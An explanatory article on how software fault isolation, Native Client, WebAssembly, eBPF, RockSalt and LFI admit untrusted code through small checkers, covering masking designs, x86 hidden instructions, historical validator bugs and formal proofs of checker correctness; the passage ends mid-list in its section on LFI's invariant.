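# Admitting untrusted code through small checkers: software fault isolation, Native Client, WebAssembly and eBPF

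## What does it mean to admit code by checking it?

Software fault isolation, Native Client, WebAssembly and eBPF are techniques for running untrusted code inside a larger program that the code could damage, called the host. The host may be a web browser, a database or an operating-system kernel. In all four techniques, a much smaller program, the checker, reads the code before it runs and either admits or rejects it. The checker bases its decision only on the code, so the host does not have to trust the producer (the person or compiler that made the code).

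### Why foreign code shares the host's memory

Operating systems already keep programs apart by giving each running program, or process, its own address space, a private set of memory addresses. The hardware stops one process from touching another's memory. This is slow when two pieces of code must call each other often. According to *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993), a single call between address spaces requires a trap into the kernel, a copy of every argument, the saving and restoring of registers (the processor's own small storage slots), a switch of address space and a trap back out. The return repeats all these steps. On the DECstation workstation used in the paper, an ordinary procedure call took 0.1 microseconds, while a round trip between two processes took about 205 microseconds.

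"Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation" uses POSTGRES as its test case, a database whose users can add their own data types, written in C. One benchmark query made about 1.4 million calls into this user-written code. At 205 microseconds each, the calls alone would take nearly five minutes.

Loading the extension straight into the host's address space removes both that overhead and the protection. Wahbe and colleagues mention the desktop publishing program Quark XPress, whose third-party extensions could corrupt its internal data, and whose customers did not distinguish Quark's bugs from those in the extensions. Programs now commonly run untrusted code. *Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) lists cloud servers, kernels, browsers and smart contracts among the places where this happens.

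A host could instead accept only extensions written in a language that rules out stray memory accesses. That would exclude the large amount of existing C and C++ code. It would also make the language's whole compiler or interpreter critical to security, as Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) point out in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*.

### The design of 1993

Wahbe and colleagues kept trusted and untrusted code in one address space and modified the untrusted code. Their method, software fault isolation (SFI), gives each untrusted module a fault domain made up of two blocks of memory, called segments. One holds the module's code and the other its data, so the module cannot overwrite its own instructions while running. All addresses in a segment share the same upper bits, called the segment identifier, and no address outside the segment has them. Checking these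 bits is therefore enough to tell whether an address is in the segment.

Many instructions need no check at run time. For example, a checker can read the target of a store to a fixed address, or of a jump over a fixed distance, from the code itself. Stores and jumps that take their target from a register are harder to check, because the register's value depends on what the program has computed so far. Wahbe and colleagues call these "unsafe instructions" and describe two ways of guarding them.

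Segment matching puts four instructions in front of the store. They copy the address into a reserved register, shift it until only the segment identifier remains, compare that with the correct identifier, and trap if the two differ. The trap identifies the offending instruction, which is useful for debugging. Address sandboxing needs only two instructions and makes no comparison. The first clears the upper bits of the address, and the second writes the segment's identifier in their place, so the address lies inside the segment whatever it was before. Later authors call this address masking.

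*Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Tan, 2017) gives the example of a data region that runs from 0x12340000 to 0x1234FFFF. In these hexadecimal addresses, the first four digits after "0x" represent the upper 16 bits, so the region's identifier is 0x1234. Suppose a module stores to two addresses, one in its region and one in the host's memory.

| Step | Address inside | Address outside |
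|---|---|---|
| Address the module computed | 0x12345678 | 0x56789ABC |
| After clearing the upper bits | 0x00005678 | 0x00009ABC |
| After inserting the identifier | 0x12345678 | 0x12349ABC |

Masking leaves the legal address unchanged, so it does not alter the results of a program that stays in bounds. It changes the illegal address to 0x12349ABC, which is in the module's own data, and the store overwrites whatever is there. If the module needed that data, it may later crash or return nonsense, with no indication of which instruction was at fault. The host's memory at 0x56789ABC is untouched. Segment matching would have stopped the same store when it compared 0x5678 with 0x1234.

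The masking would not protect memory if the module could jump past the inserted instructions and land directly on the store. Wahbe and colleagues therefore set aside dedicated registers, five of them for address sandboxing, which only the inserted code may change. Every unsafe store or jump must take its target address from one of these registers. If a jump skips the masking, the store uses the address already in the dedicated register. That address was masked earlier, so the store writes to the wrong place but stays inside the segment.

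The design also places unmapped memory, which Wahbe and colleagues call guard zones, on either side of a segment. The compiler can then mask a base address and add a small offset without masking again, because an address that overshoots the segment lands in a guard zone and the hardware stops the program. Control can leave the fault domain only through a table of fixed jumps to trusted routines. The basic version guards stores and jumps but not reads, so a module could still read the host's secrets. Wahbe and colleagues also built a version that guards reads, but it slows programs more.

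### A large producer and a small checker

In the 1993 prototype, a modified C compiler inserted the extra instructions. Because a hostile producer could leave them out, a separate verifier inspected the finished machine code when the host loaded it. A jump through a register may land on any instruction in the module, so execution can reach a store without passing through the instructions before it. The dedicated registers solve this problem as well. The verifier finds each instruction that changes one of them and follows the code from there, usually for a few instructions, until a store uses the register or execution might jump elsewhere. It rejects the module unless it can confirm that the register holds a legal address by that point.

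The argument is by induction. The dedicated registers hold legal addresses when the module starts, and every stretch of code that changes one leaves a legal address in it, so they hold legal addresses whenever a jump occurs, wherever it lands. The verifier works without any information about the program's purpose.

The whole approach depends on it being much easier to check that the guards are in place than to produce fast confined code. To produce that code, a compiler has to parse a language, allocate registers and optimise loops, and a bug in any of these steps can ruin the result. Tan gives a realistic case, in which a late optimisation pass that ignores the SFI policy moves or deletes the inserted guards. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) reports a checker of fewer than 600 C statements for Google's browser sandbox of that name, while producing the code took a modified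 compiler, assembler and linker. The LFI project, which develops a recent SFI system for ARM and x86 processors, has a verifier of a few hundred lines, so its developers claim that bugs in the big compilers LLVM and GCC cannot let code escape the sandbox. That claim depends on the verifier being correct, but the verifier is short enough for a careful reader to read in full.

This descendant changes the 1993 idea only a little. LLVM now supports this version, which reserves one register for the sandbox's start address and another that must always hold an address within the sandbox. Because the sandbox is exactly 4 GiB and starts at a multiple of that size, a single addition of an address's lower 32 bits to the start address replaces the two older masking instructions.

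Separating the two jobs has a price. Wahbe and colleagues note that compiler and verifier must agree on the exact form of the guards, so a cleverer way of confining code is useless until the checker can recognise it. (Proof-carrying code, in which the producer supplies a proof of safety along with the program, is one attempt to loosen that tie.)

### Three later systems

Native Client ran x86 machine code, the kind that most desktop processors execute, inside a web page. Before a module ran, a validator checked that it could identify every instruction the module might reach, that none of them was forbidden, and that jumps could land only on instructions it had inspected. The processor then ran the same code directly, and its memory-segment hardware kept reads and writes inside the sandbox.

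WebAssembly is a code format for an abstract machine. Under the W3C (2026) standard, a validator type-checks the instructions of each function, confirming, for example, that every operation will find operands of the right type. The host's engine then runs the valid module, normally after translating it into machine code, and stops it if it tries to access anything outside the bounds of its memory.

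eBPF lets users load small programs into a running Linux kernel, and its verifier, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, descends all possible paths through a program and simulates every instruction. Once the verifier has established that the program is safe and will finish, the kernel compiles it to machine code and attaches it to a hook, a point in the kernel at which it will run, as *Keel* (2026) describes.

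Native Client ran the same bytes that its validator had checked. With WebAssembly and eBPF, a compiler usually translates the code after the check, and a mistake in that translation can undo what the checker established.

### Soundness, and why safe programs fail the check

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For an SFI system, this includes the checker, the processor, the operating system's memory protection and the runtime, which sets up the sandbox and answers its calls. The producer's compiler is not included, but for WebAssembly and eBPF the trusted computing base does include the compiler that runs after the check.

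A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks the policy. Soundness holds only under stated assumptions. The LFI verifier, for instance, relies on the runtime to leave 4 GiB of unmapped memory on each side of the sandbox. A checker that refuses every program is sound, so to be useful a checker must also accept most of the safe programs that people want to run. Refusing a safe program is called a false rejection.

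A sound checker, meaning one that never accepts an unsafe program, must reject some safe programs if it always reaches a verdict. Given any program P, we can build a second program that runs P inside the sandbox and then writes to the host's memory. The second program is safe exactly when P never finishes. A checker that classified every such program correctly could therefore determine whether any given P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in general. A real sandbox has finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle, but there are far too many possible states to check in practice. Sotoudeh and Yedidia accordingly describe the LFI verifier as "sound but incomplete".

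How much it matters that a checker rejects harmless code depends on who has to fix the code. Sotoudeh and Yedidia remark that ordinary compilers rarely produce code that passes the LFI verifier, even when the code is harmless. A rewriting tool can find the instructions that would fail and replace them with guarded ones. The program that writes to the host after running P is also accepted once a mask has made its last store harmless. SFI changes the program so that its safety is easy to check, which avoids the undecidable question of whether the original was safe.

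The eBPF verifier mostly has to accept or reject a program as it stands, so the programmer may have to resolve a false rejection. In a simple case from *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026), an unsafe operation is on a branch that can never run, but the verifier doesn't detect that the branch is dead and analyzes it anyway. The standard verifier rejected all five of the paper's safe test programs of this kind. The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs, which, unlike false rejections, endangers the kernel. *BeePL* (2025) cites earlier research and published vulnerabilities as evidence of both kinds of error.

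### Confinement, termination and correctness

Saying that code passed a check means little unless you know which policy the checker enforced. People easily confuse three policies.

Confinement limits where a program may read, write and jump. Under Tan's definition of the SFI policy, all memory accesses must stay in the data region, and all jumps must stay in the code region or go to an approved outside address. This is weaker than what programmers usually mean by memory safety, because a module may write past the end of one of its own arrays and overwrite the next, as long as the write stays in the data region.

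A perfectly confined module can still loop forever. Wahbe and colleagues relied on a timer that lets trusted code interrupt a call that runs too long, and Tan lists hoarding processor time and memory among the things SFI does not prevent. WebAssembly's validator also accepts endless loops. Among these systems, only eBPF has a verifier that must establish before loading that a program will end, because a program that never returned from a kernel hook could hang part of the kernel.

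None of these checkers examines whether a program behaves correctly. To do so, a checker would need a description of what the program is supposed to compute, and the host supplies none. A packet filter that drops the wrong packets can pass, and so can an image library that returns a corrupted picture. Yee and colleagues concluded that a Native Client module may send arbitrary data to the other parts of an application, and that whoever receives the data is responsible for validating it.

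## How did Native Client check x86 machine code?

### Instructions hidden inside other instructions

Wahbe and colleagues built their 1993 verifier for the MIPS and Alpha processors, on which every instruction is four bytes long and starts at an address that is a multiple of four. A jump on these processors always lands on an instruction that the verifier has already read. x86 instructions are between 1 and 15 bytes long and can start at any address. The processor decodes whatever bytes it finds at the target of a jump, even if the compiler meant them as the middle of another instruction.

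The notes for an MIT lecture on the paper by Yee and colleagues illustrate this with the hexadecimal bytes 25 CD 80 00 00.

| Decoding starts at | Bytes used | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First byte | 25 CD 80 00 00 | `and eax, 0x000080CD` | Clears some bits of the register eax |
| Second byte | CD 80 | `int 0x80` | Calls the Linux kernel |

A disassembler, which translates machine code into readable instructions, shows only the harmless AND instruction if it starts at the first byte, because it reads the bytes CD 80 as part of a constant. If the module jumps to the second byte instead, those same bytes make a system call, which can ask the operating system to open a file or start a program.

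A checker that searched for dangerous instructions starting at every byte would reject many harmless programs, because constants and addresses often contain such bytes by accident. It is also hard for a compiler to avoid them. McCamant and Morrisett explain in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* (2006) that the hidden instructions depend on the exact encoding of the intended ones, so most attempts to change the hidden instructions would garble the intended ones. The dedicated registers of 1993 don't help either, because a hidden store can use any register.

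### PittSFIeld's aligned chunks

McCamant and Morrisett restricted where jumps can land. Their system, PittSFIeld, divides the code into 16-byte chunks that start at multiples of 16. The producer runs a rewriting tool that pads the code with instructions that do nothing, so that no instruction crosses a chunk boundary. Every multiple of 16 is then the start of an intended instruction. Before each jump through a register, the tool inserts a mask that clears the lowest four bits of the target, which rounds it down to a multiple of 16. The tool places calls at the end of a chunk so that the return address, which comes just after the call, is also a multiple of 16.

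A module can therefore enter a chunk only at its first instruction. If a mask and the store it guards are in the same chunk, no jump can reach the store without going through the mask, so PittSFIeld needs no dedicated registers. It also uses only one masking instruction where the 1993 design used two. Its data region runs from 0x20000000 to 0x20FFFFFF, and the mask is an AND with 0x20FFFFFF. For example, the address 0x56789ABC becomes 0x00789ABC, which is outside the data region but inside the first 16 MB of memory. PittSFIeld keeps nothing there that a stray store could damage.

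The verifier reads the code once, from top to bottom. After an instruction that masks a register, it marks that register as safe to store through. It removes the mark after one more instruction or at the end of the chunk, whichever comes first. It rejects any program with an instruction it does not recognise.

Two earlier x86 tools, MiSFIT and SASI, relied on the code producer's C compiler to keep the stack pointer (the register that holds the address of a program's temporary data) inside the legal region. McCamant and Morrisett wrote a short C program that moved the pointer out of that region through a series of small allocations, and both tools would have let the program write outside the sandbox. The checker needed to ensure for itself that the pointer stayed inside the region.

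### Native Client's rules

Native Client adopted the aligned chunks and enlarged them to 32 bytes, and its developers later called them bundles. Yee and colleagues list seven constraints that every module must meet.

| | Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Nothing can write to the code after loading | The processor runs the same bytes that the validator read |
| C2 | The module's addresses start at zero, and its code at 64 KB | A jump mask does not have to add a base address |
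| C3 | Every jump or call through a register uses a fixed masked pair | These jumps land only at the start of a bundle |
| C4 | At least one halt instruction pads the code to the end of a memory page | Execution that runs off the end stops |
| C5 | No instruction or masked pair crosses a 32-byte boundary | Every bundle starts with an intended instruction |
| C6 | Reading straight through from the start finds every valid instruction | The validator misses nothing |
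| C7 | Jumps to fixed addresses go to valid instructions | They cannot reach hidden instructions |

The masked pair in C3, called nacljmp, is an AND that clears the lowest five bits of a register, followed by a jump to the address in that register. For example, a target of 0x10047 becomes 0x10040. Together the two instructions take five bytes. The validator treats them as one unit, so no code may jump directly to the second.

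Native Client kept the module inside its memory with x86 segments, a hardware feature that gives each memory access a starting address and a size limit. The runtime set the code segment to end where the module's code ended and gave the other segments a 256 MB region. Any access beyond a segment's limit caused a trap. Ordinary loads and stores therefore needed no masks, but the validator had to forbid every instruction that could change a segment.

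Native Client also forbade system calls and the ordinary return instruction. A return takes its target address from the stack, where another thread could change it between the check and the jump. Modules instead had to load the address into a register and then use the masked pair. PittSFIeld had kept the return instruction for speed and masked the address on the stack, which is safe only if a single thread uses the sandbox.

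The x86 instruction set is very large, and the validators for 32-bit and 64-bit processors both restrict which parts of it a program may use. Google's *NaCl SFI model on x86-64 systems* specifies an allowlist, so the 64-bit validator rejects any instruction that is not on the list. This excludes a few harmless instructions because the compiler GCC does not need them. An early 32-bit validator allowed most prefixes, which are optional bytes in front of an instruction that modify its meaning. During testing, some combinations of prefixes hung the processor so badly that only switching off the power helped. Yee and colleagues then permitted only prefixes with a known use.

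### From the first byte to the verdict

The validator goes through the code twice. On the first pass, it starts at the first instruction, decodes it, checks that it is permitted and does not cross a bundle boundary, and adds its address to a list of valid jump targets. It then moves forward by the length of the instruction and repeats this until the end of the code. If it finds a jump through a register, it checks that the right mask instruction comes immediately before it in the same bundle, and it leaves the jump's address off the list.

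On the second pass the validator computes the target of each jump or call to a fixed address and looks it up in the list. Suppose a module starts with these four instructions.

| Address | Bytes | Instruction | Valid jump target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x10000 | 25 CD 80 00 00 | `and eax, 0x000080CD` | Yes |
| 0x10005 | 83 E0 E0 | `and eax, 0xFFFFFFE0` | Yes |
| 0x10008 | FF E0 | `jmp eax` | No |
| 0x1000A | EB F5 | `jmp 0x10001` | Yes |

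The first pass finds nothing wrong, because all four instructions are permitted, they fit in one bundle, and the jump through eax follows its mask. On the second pass, the validator finds that the last instruction jumps to 0x10001, where the hidden system call starts. It rejects the module because that address is not on the list. It would also reject a jump to 0x10008, which would skip the mask, but it would accept a jump to 0x10000.

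These checks are useful only if the processor can never execute an instruction that the first pass did not decode. Yee and colleagues prove this by considering the three ways execution can move from one instruction to the next. It can continue to the following instruction, which the validator decoded next. It can jump to a fixed address, which the second pass has looked up among the decoded instructions. Or it can jump through a register, in which case the mask sends it to a multiple of 32, where the validator has always found an instruction because no instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary. An execution that starts at a decoded instruction therefore reaches only decoded instructions. The segment hardware keeps it from leaving the code region, and C1 keeps the code bytes from changing.

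The module can also jump to the 64 KB below its own code, where the runtime keeps trampolines, short trusted routines that lead out of the sandbox. Trampolines contain instructions that the validator would forbid in a module. Each one starts at an address that is a multiple of 32, so a masked jump can reach its beginning but not its middle.

The proof covers only ordinary jumps and calls. Hardware errors such as division by zero also divert execution, and Native Client handled them by ending the module's process. The proof also assumes that the validator computes each instruction's length correctly. A single wrong length would make the validator and the processor split the following bytes into different instructions, so the list would not match the program that runs.

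### Doing without segments

Processor makers dropped segment limits when they extended x86 to 64 bits, and ARM processors, common in phones, had never had them. In *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures* (2010), Sehr, Muth and colleagues therefore went back to confining memory accesses in software.

On 64-bit x86, the sandbox is a 4 GB region whose starting address is held in one register, r15. The module may read r15 but not change it. Any instruction that writes the lower 32 bits of another register automatically clears the upper 32, leaving a number below 4 GB. Adding this number to r15 gives an address inside the sandbox. Programs often do a 32-bit operation just before a memory access anyway, so clearing the upper bits may require no extra instruction. The validator checks that the 32-bit operation comes immediately before the access, in the same bundle,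 and that no direct jump lands between the two.

An x86 instruction can also multiply the offset by up to 8 and add a constant of up to 2 GB. From an address in the 4 GB sandbox, a module could therefore reach at most 4 + 32 + 2 = 38 GB above the sandbox's start. According to Google, the system leaves 40 GB of unmapped memory on each side of the sandbox, and an access outside the sandbox traps in these guard regions. The module thus occupies 84 GB of address space, most of it empty. A jump through a register takes three instructions: one to round the target down to a multiple of 32, one to add r15, and the jump itself.

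ARM's standard instructions, unlike x86's, are all four bytes long, so once Sehr and colleagues had excluded the shorter Thumb encodings, the code could not contain hidden instructions. They kept bundles, now 16 bytes long, so that a jump could not skip a mask and land on the instruction it protected. Bundles also allowed constants to be stored among the code, as is common on ARM. A bundle of constants starts with an invalid instruction, so a jump into it stops the program.

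The ARM sandbox is the lowest 1 GB of memory, where the top two bits of every address are zero. Jumps use a mask that clears these two bits and the lowest four. For stores, Sehr and colleagues preferred to test the address first and then use a conditional store, which takes effect only if the top two bits are zero. On the Cortex-A8 processor, this avoided a two-cycle delay that would have tripled the time taken by the added instruction.

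| | 32-bit x86 | 64-bit x86 | ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle size | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 16 bytes |
| Registers reserved | None | One | None |
| What confines stores | Segment hardware | 32-bit offset from r15 and guard regions | Test of the top two bits and guard pages |
| Store outside the sandbox | Trap | Goes to an address inside the sandbox | Usually no effect |
| Jump outside the sandbox | Trap | Goes to an address inside the sandbox | Goes to an address inside the sandbox |

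The two new designs published in 2010 did not stop a module from reading outside its sandbox. Sehr and colleagues considered this acceptable because the module ran in a separate process from the browser, so cookies and other secrets were not in its address space. Google's later rules for 64-bit x86 restrict reads in the same way as writes.

### The errors people found

Google's tests found critical defects in the first validator before anyone outside the company had seen it. The team generated random instructions, enumerated all valid instructions and randomly altered test programs. Yee and colleagues reported in their paper that these tests had found no new defects for a while.

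In December 2008, an outside user found a way past the validator. *Kudos for the first validated exploit!* (Chen, 2008) explains the mistake. An x86 call can go to the address in a register, or to an address stored in memory at the location the register gives. The validator accepted both after a mask. In the second case, the mask aligns the memory location but not the address stored there, so the call can land on any byte of the module, including a hidden system call.

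The designers knew that such calls were unsafe and forbade them in their paper, but the validator didn't check for them. It compared the instruction's first byte with the expected value, then checked the part of the second byte that distinguishes calls from jumps, but not the part that distinguishes registers from memory. The fix added one condition. A reader of the mailing list then noticed that the paper contained the same mistake, with a pair of brackets that turned the approved jump into the forbidden kind. The designers confirmed that this was a typographical error.

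Google held a public contest in 2009 to find more bugs. Over 600 people took part, according to Google's *Native Client Security Contest* (2009), and a jury picked five winning teams. Google's *Security Contest Archive* lists 20 issues for these teams, 12 of them from the first-place team, Mark Dowd and Ben Hawkes. (The archive lists four issues for the second-place team, but the results announcement lists three.) The archive does not sort the issues by component, but Hawkes (2009), in *Exploiting Native Client*, describes five of the first-place team's bugs in enough detail to tell which component each was in.

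| Bug | Where Hawkes places it | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory in remote calls | Browser plugin | Integer overflow |
| Type confusion in remote calls | Browser plugin | Treating data of one type as another |
| Prefixes on two-byte jumps | Validator | A check that covered only some encodings |
| Direction flag | Validator, with damage in the runtime | Processor state carried out of the sandbox |
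| Memory unmapping | Runtime | Faulty handling of requests to map and unmap memory |

The prefix bug resembles the one from 2008. x86 jumps have either a one-byte or a two-byte operation code. The validator checked prefixes only on jumps with one-byte codes, so a prefix could send a jump with a two-byte code to a different address from the one the validator had computed. Hawkes reports that such a jump could reach the trusted runtime. During the contest, Google closed off the whole bottom 64 KB of the module's address space. The release announcement, *new NaCl release*, describes this as extra protection against 16-bit address arithmetic. The trampolines moved up to the next 64 KB, according to a later version of the paper by Yee and colleagues.

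I would hesitate to blame the validator alone for the direction-flag bug.

The direction flag determines whether x86 copying instructions work upwards or downwards through memory, and a module that sets it does no harm inside its sandbox. The trampolines failed to clear the flag when control left the sandbox, so trusted code written to copy forwards copied backwards and overwrote its own data. The validator's rules covered addresses and jumps but not processor settings that persist across a call into the runtime.

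The second-placed team found bugs in the surrounding code. Google describes them as an uninitialised table of function pointers, an error during memory allocation and an object deleted twice. These are typical C++ mistakes, whereas the validator was written in C. As the memory-unmapping bug shows, the surrounding code matters even when the validator is right, because C1 holds only if the runtime refuses requests that would alter checked code.

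Both bugs that let a module jump to an unchecked address came from partial, hand-written decoding. The validator had to determine only an instruction's length, whether it was permitted and where it might jump. This kept the decoder to about 1,700 bytes of machine code, but the programmers had to think of every combination of prefix, operation code and addressing mode that mattered, and any they forgot could pass as safe. For PittSFIeld's verifiers, McCamant and Morrisett used existing disassemblers that were much larger than the verifiers themselves. They recognised that a smaller decoder would reduce the amount of trusted code, but they preferred one that other people had already tested.

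Google concluded from the contest that Native Client had no fundamental design flaw. The known validator bugs fit that conclusion, because they broke the proof's assumption that the validator decodes instructions correctly but revealed no error in its reasoning. Aitel (2009), in *The inability to deliver a secure implementation is an architectural flaw*, rejected this distinction between design and implementation flaws. In a reply on the same mailing list, Halvar pointed out that the validator's checks assume aligned jumps. An attacker who takes control of a jump in the trusted code can jump to unaligned addresses, and so can use all the hidden instructions in a module that passed the check.

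Hawkes expected to find more bugs but tentatively endorsed Native Client, provided that it had further layers of defence. Google was already adding an outer sandbox that restricted the whole process's system calls. The validator had at least one more vulnerability, which Intruder lists without details for versions of Chrome before 17.0.963.56. By then researchers were working on RockSalt, a replacement validator with a machine-checked proof.

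## Can the checker itself be proved correct?

Google's tests of the Native Client validator found many errors, but testing could not show that none remained. A proof can show this if someone first defines exactly what the checker does, what the processor does with each instruction, and what a module must never do. In *RockSalt* (2012), Morrisett, Tan and colleagues wrote all three definitions in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their checker, also named RockSalt, enforces Native Client's rules for 32-bit x86 code but does not support floating-point instructions.

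Morrisett and colleagues proved their checker, RockSalt, correct once, so the host doesn't need a new proof for each module. An earlier verified system for ARM processors constructed a proof for each program. By their account, this took about 2.5 hours for a 300-instruction program, while RockSalt checks about a million instructions per second.

### Patterns in place of a hand-written decoder

Hand-written decoding had caused both of Native Client's jump bugs, and Morrisett and colleagues wrote that they "couldn't stomach the idea of proving the correctness of a hand-written x86 decoder". Instead, they described the legal instructions with regular expressions, which are patterns built from fixed symbols, sequences, choices and repetitions. Their symbols were single bits, so they could copy the patterns from the tables in Intel's manual.

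RockSalt checks code against three patterns. The first matches instructions that continue to the next instruction, the second matches jumps and calls to fixed addresses, and the third matches Native Client's masked pairs, in which an AND on a register is followed by a jump or call through that register. RockSalt rejects any code that fits none of these patterns.

A program written in Coq turns each pattern into a table. Starting with the whole pattern, it works out what may still follow each of the 256 possible next bytes. Each distinct result becomes a state in the table, and the program does the same for each new state until no more appear. The largest of the three tables has 61 states. To match code against a pattern, the checker looks up its current state and the next byte in the table, moves to the state listed there, and repeats this until it reaches a state that means "accept" or "reject".

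The validator bug of 2008 shows the benefit. Google's validator accepted a call to an address stored in memory as if it were a call to the address in a register. RockSalt distinguishes the two.

| Bytes | Instructions | RockSalt's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 83 E0 E0 FF E0 | `and eax, 0xFFFFFFE0`, then `jmp eax` | Accepts the masked pair |
| 83 E0 E0 FF D0 | `and eax, 0xFFFFFFE0`, then `call eax` | Accepts the masked pair |
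| 83 E0 E0 FF 10 | `and eax, 0xFFFFFFE0`, then `call [eax]` | Accepts the AND alone, then rejects the call |

The top two bits of the last byte determine whether the instruction uses a register or memory. The pattern for masked pairs requires both bits to be 1, but in the byte 10 both are 0. The checker then accepts the AND by itself, because it is a legal instruction, and moves on to the bytes FF 10. These match none of the patterns, so the checker rejects the module.

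A short routine, the driver, applies the tables from the first byte of the code to the last. Like Google's validator, it records valid jump targets as it goes and checks the fixed jumps against them at the end. It also requires every multiple of 32 to be a valid target. Only the first byte of a masked pair is a valid target, so this test catches any pair that crosses a bundle boundary.

RockSalt's checker is about 80 lines of Coq, which the researchers translated by hand into fewer than 100 lines of C, not counting the tables. Google's validator had about 600 statements, but some of them handled floating-point instructions or identified the processor, which RockSalt does not do. On a generated C program of about 200,000 lines, Google's validator took 0.90 seconds and RockSalt took 0.24. On small benchmark programs, their times did not differ measurably.

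### What the RockSalt theorem covers

The theorem concerns states of the machine, meaning the contents of its registers and memory at one moment. Morrisett and colleagues call a state *appropriate* if it meets these conditions:

- The module's original code and data segments do not overlap.
- The segment registers still point to those segments.
- The next instruction to run is in the code segment.
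- The code segment still holds the bytes that the checker read.

An appropriate state is *locally safe* if its next instruction also starts a match from one of the three tables. A state is *1-safe* if every state that can follow it is locally safe. More generally, it is *k-safe* if execution must return to a locally safe state within *k* instructions and every state on the way is appropriate. The theorem is that if the checker accepts a module, every locally safe state is *k*-safe for some *k*.

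*k* is always 1 or 2. The definition has to allow 2 because of masked pairs. After the AND has run, the next instruction is a jump that is not a valid target, so the state is not locally safe again until the jump has run.

If a module starts in a locally safe state, its segment registers and code therefore never change. The segment hardware confines its reads and writes for as long as it runs.

The proof has a separate case for each of the three patterns. For both kinds of jump, the argument is much the same as the one Yee and colleagues made by hand, but written in Coq. For an instruction that continues to the next one, the proof shows that it does not change the segment registers, writes only to the data segments, and moves execution forward by exactly its own length.

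All this would fail if the checker and the processor could disagree about where an instruction ends. Morrisett and colleagues therefore proved that, in their model of x86, no sequence of bits encodes two different instructions and no instruction's encoding is the beginning of another's. Their first attempt failed because they had copied one bit wrongly in a rare encoding of the MOV instruction, which made it overlap with another instruction. They had also been running compiled programs through the model and comparing the results with those from a real processor, but this had not exposed the error because compilers avoid that encoding.

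The definitions of the processor and the checker fill about 5,000 lines of Coq, and the proofs another 10,000.

### What stayed trusted

The theorem is about the Coq version of the checker, but a browser would run the C version. Morrisett and colleagues could have had Coq generate an OCaml program automatically, but that would have added the OCaml compiler and runtime to the trusted computing base. They judged it less risky to translate the checker to C by hand, and they tested the result against Google's validator. The two agreed on over two thousand randomly generated C programs, but these had all been compiled with Native Client's own compiler, so they mainly tested whether both checkers accepted safe code. For unsafe code, the researchers relied on programs they had written by hand.

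The host also has to trust the loader, which must set up separate segments and start the module at a valid address. The theorem does not cover what happens after control leaves the module. For example, it would not have ruled out the direction-flag bug of 2009, because its definition of an appropriate state does not restrict that flag.

The proof's largest assumption is that its model of the processor is accurate. The model decodes over 130 instructions and defines the behaviour of over 70, but leaves out interrupts, page tables and multiple processors. The researchers compared it with a real processor on more than 10 million executed instructions and tested it with random instruction bytes.

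*SpaceSearch* (Weitz, Lyubomirsky and colleagues, 2017) describes a more thorough comparison. Its tool, SaltShaker, compares RockSalt's model with the x86 definitions in STOKE, a program optimiser whose developers had obtained most of these definitions by automated learning. SaltShaker takes an instruction with particular operands, such as `add eax, 8`, and uses a solver to search for a starting state from which the two models give different results. If the solver finds none, the models agree on that instruction for every combination of values in the eight general registers and five flags.

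Weitz and colleagues ran the tool on 15,255 such instructions, and the models initially differed on 72.7 percent of them. Seven bugs in RockSalt's model and one on the STOKE side caused the differences. Most of RockSalt's bugs set wrong values for flags, the single bits that record facts such as whether a result was zero or an addition overflowed. Two other bugs produced wrong results. One used 32-bit values in the 16-bit versions of two bit-searching instructions, and the other read a location after overwriting it. The developers fixed all of these, and the models then matched on every instruction tested.

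Weitz and colleagues concluded that the verified checker was still "likely correct". They pointed out that most of the bugs affected only flags, and that the overwriting bug had entered the model after the checker's release. The structure of the proof supports their conclusion. Flags determine where a conditional jump goes, but the checker has validated both destinations, so a wrong flag can't lead to unchecked code. A wrong number in an ordinary register is also harmless, because the sandbox has to work whatever numbers the module computes.

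No known bug in the model endangered the sandbox, but SaltShaker would have missed the most dangerous kinds because it did not test what the sandbox depends on most. Its comparison left out memory and the segment registers and covered only 40 kinds of instruction. It also started from decoded instructions, so it could not have found an incorrect instruction length.

### Reducing the checker to a list

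LFI (Lightweight Fault Isolation) began on ARM64, the 64-bit version of ARM. ARM64 instructions all have the same length, so LFI could drop Native Client's bundles and return to the dedicated registers that software fault isolation used in 1993.

On ARM64, LFI keeps the sandbox's starting address in the register x21 and the address for loads and stores in x18. No instruction may change x21, and only LFI's guarding addition may write to x18. Suppose a program contains a load from the address in x5, which lies outside the sandbox. LFI's rewriting tool replaces the load with two instructions.

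| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Before the sequence | x21 is 0x0000000700000000 and x5 is 0x0000123456789ABC |
| `add x18, x21, w5, uxtw` | x18 becomes 0x0000000756789ABC |
| `ldr x0, [x18]` | x0 receives the eight bytes that start at that address |

As in the 1993 design, a jump that skips the guard does no harm, so the verifier does not have to check that the two instructions come together.

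The version of LFI that Yedidia published in 2024 still had some rules about sequences of instructions. Programs constantly move the stack pointer by small amounts, and LFI normally adds instructions to bring it back into the sandbox each time. Yedidia's compiler tool left out these instructions if the program was certain to access memory through the stack pointer before the next branch. If the pointer had strayed into the unmapped memory beside the sandbox, that access would stop the program. To accept this optimisation, a verifier has to look ahead for the access.

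A call to the runtime was also a fixed pair of instructions. The module loaded the address of a runtime routine into register x30, and the next instruction had to be a call through x30.

Sotoudeh and Yedidia removed the stack optimisation. They say this had minimal effect on performance, but give no figure. They also allow x30 to hold one of three approved runtime addresses at any time, so the verifier does not need to check which instruction comes next. The verifier is now just a list of allowed instructions, which a program may use in any order.

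### One instruction at a time

This simplification made a new kind of proof possible. Sotoudeh and Yedidia wrote down an invariant, a set of conditions that must hold before and after every instruction. For the LFI version with 4 GiB of unmapped memory on each side of the sandbox, the conditions are:

- x21 holds the sandbox's starting address, which is a multiple of 4 GiB and never changes.
- x18 and the stack pointer lie inside the sandbox or at most 128 MiB beyond either end.
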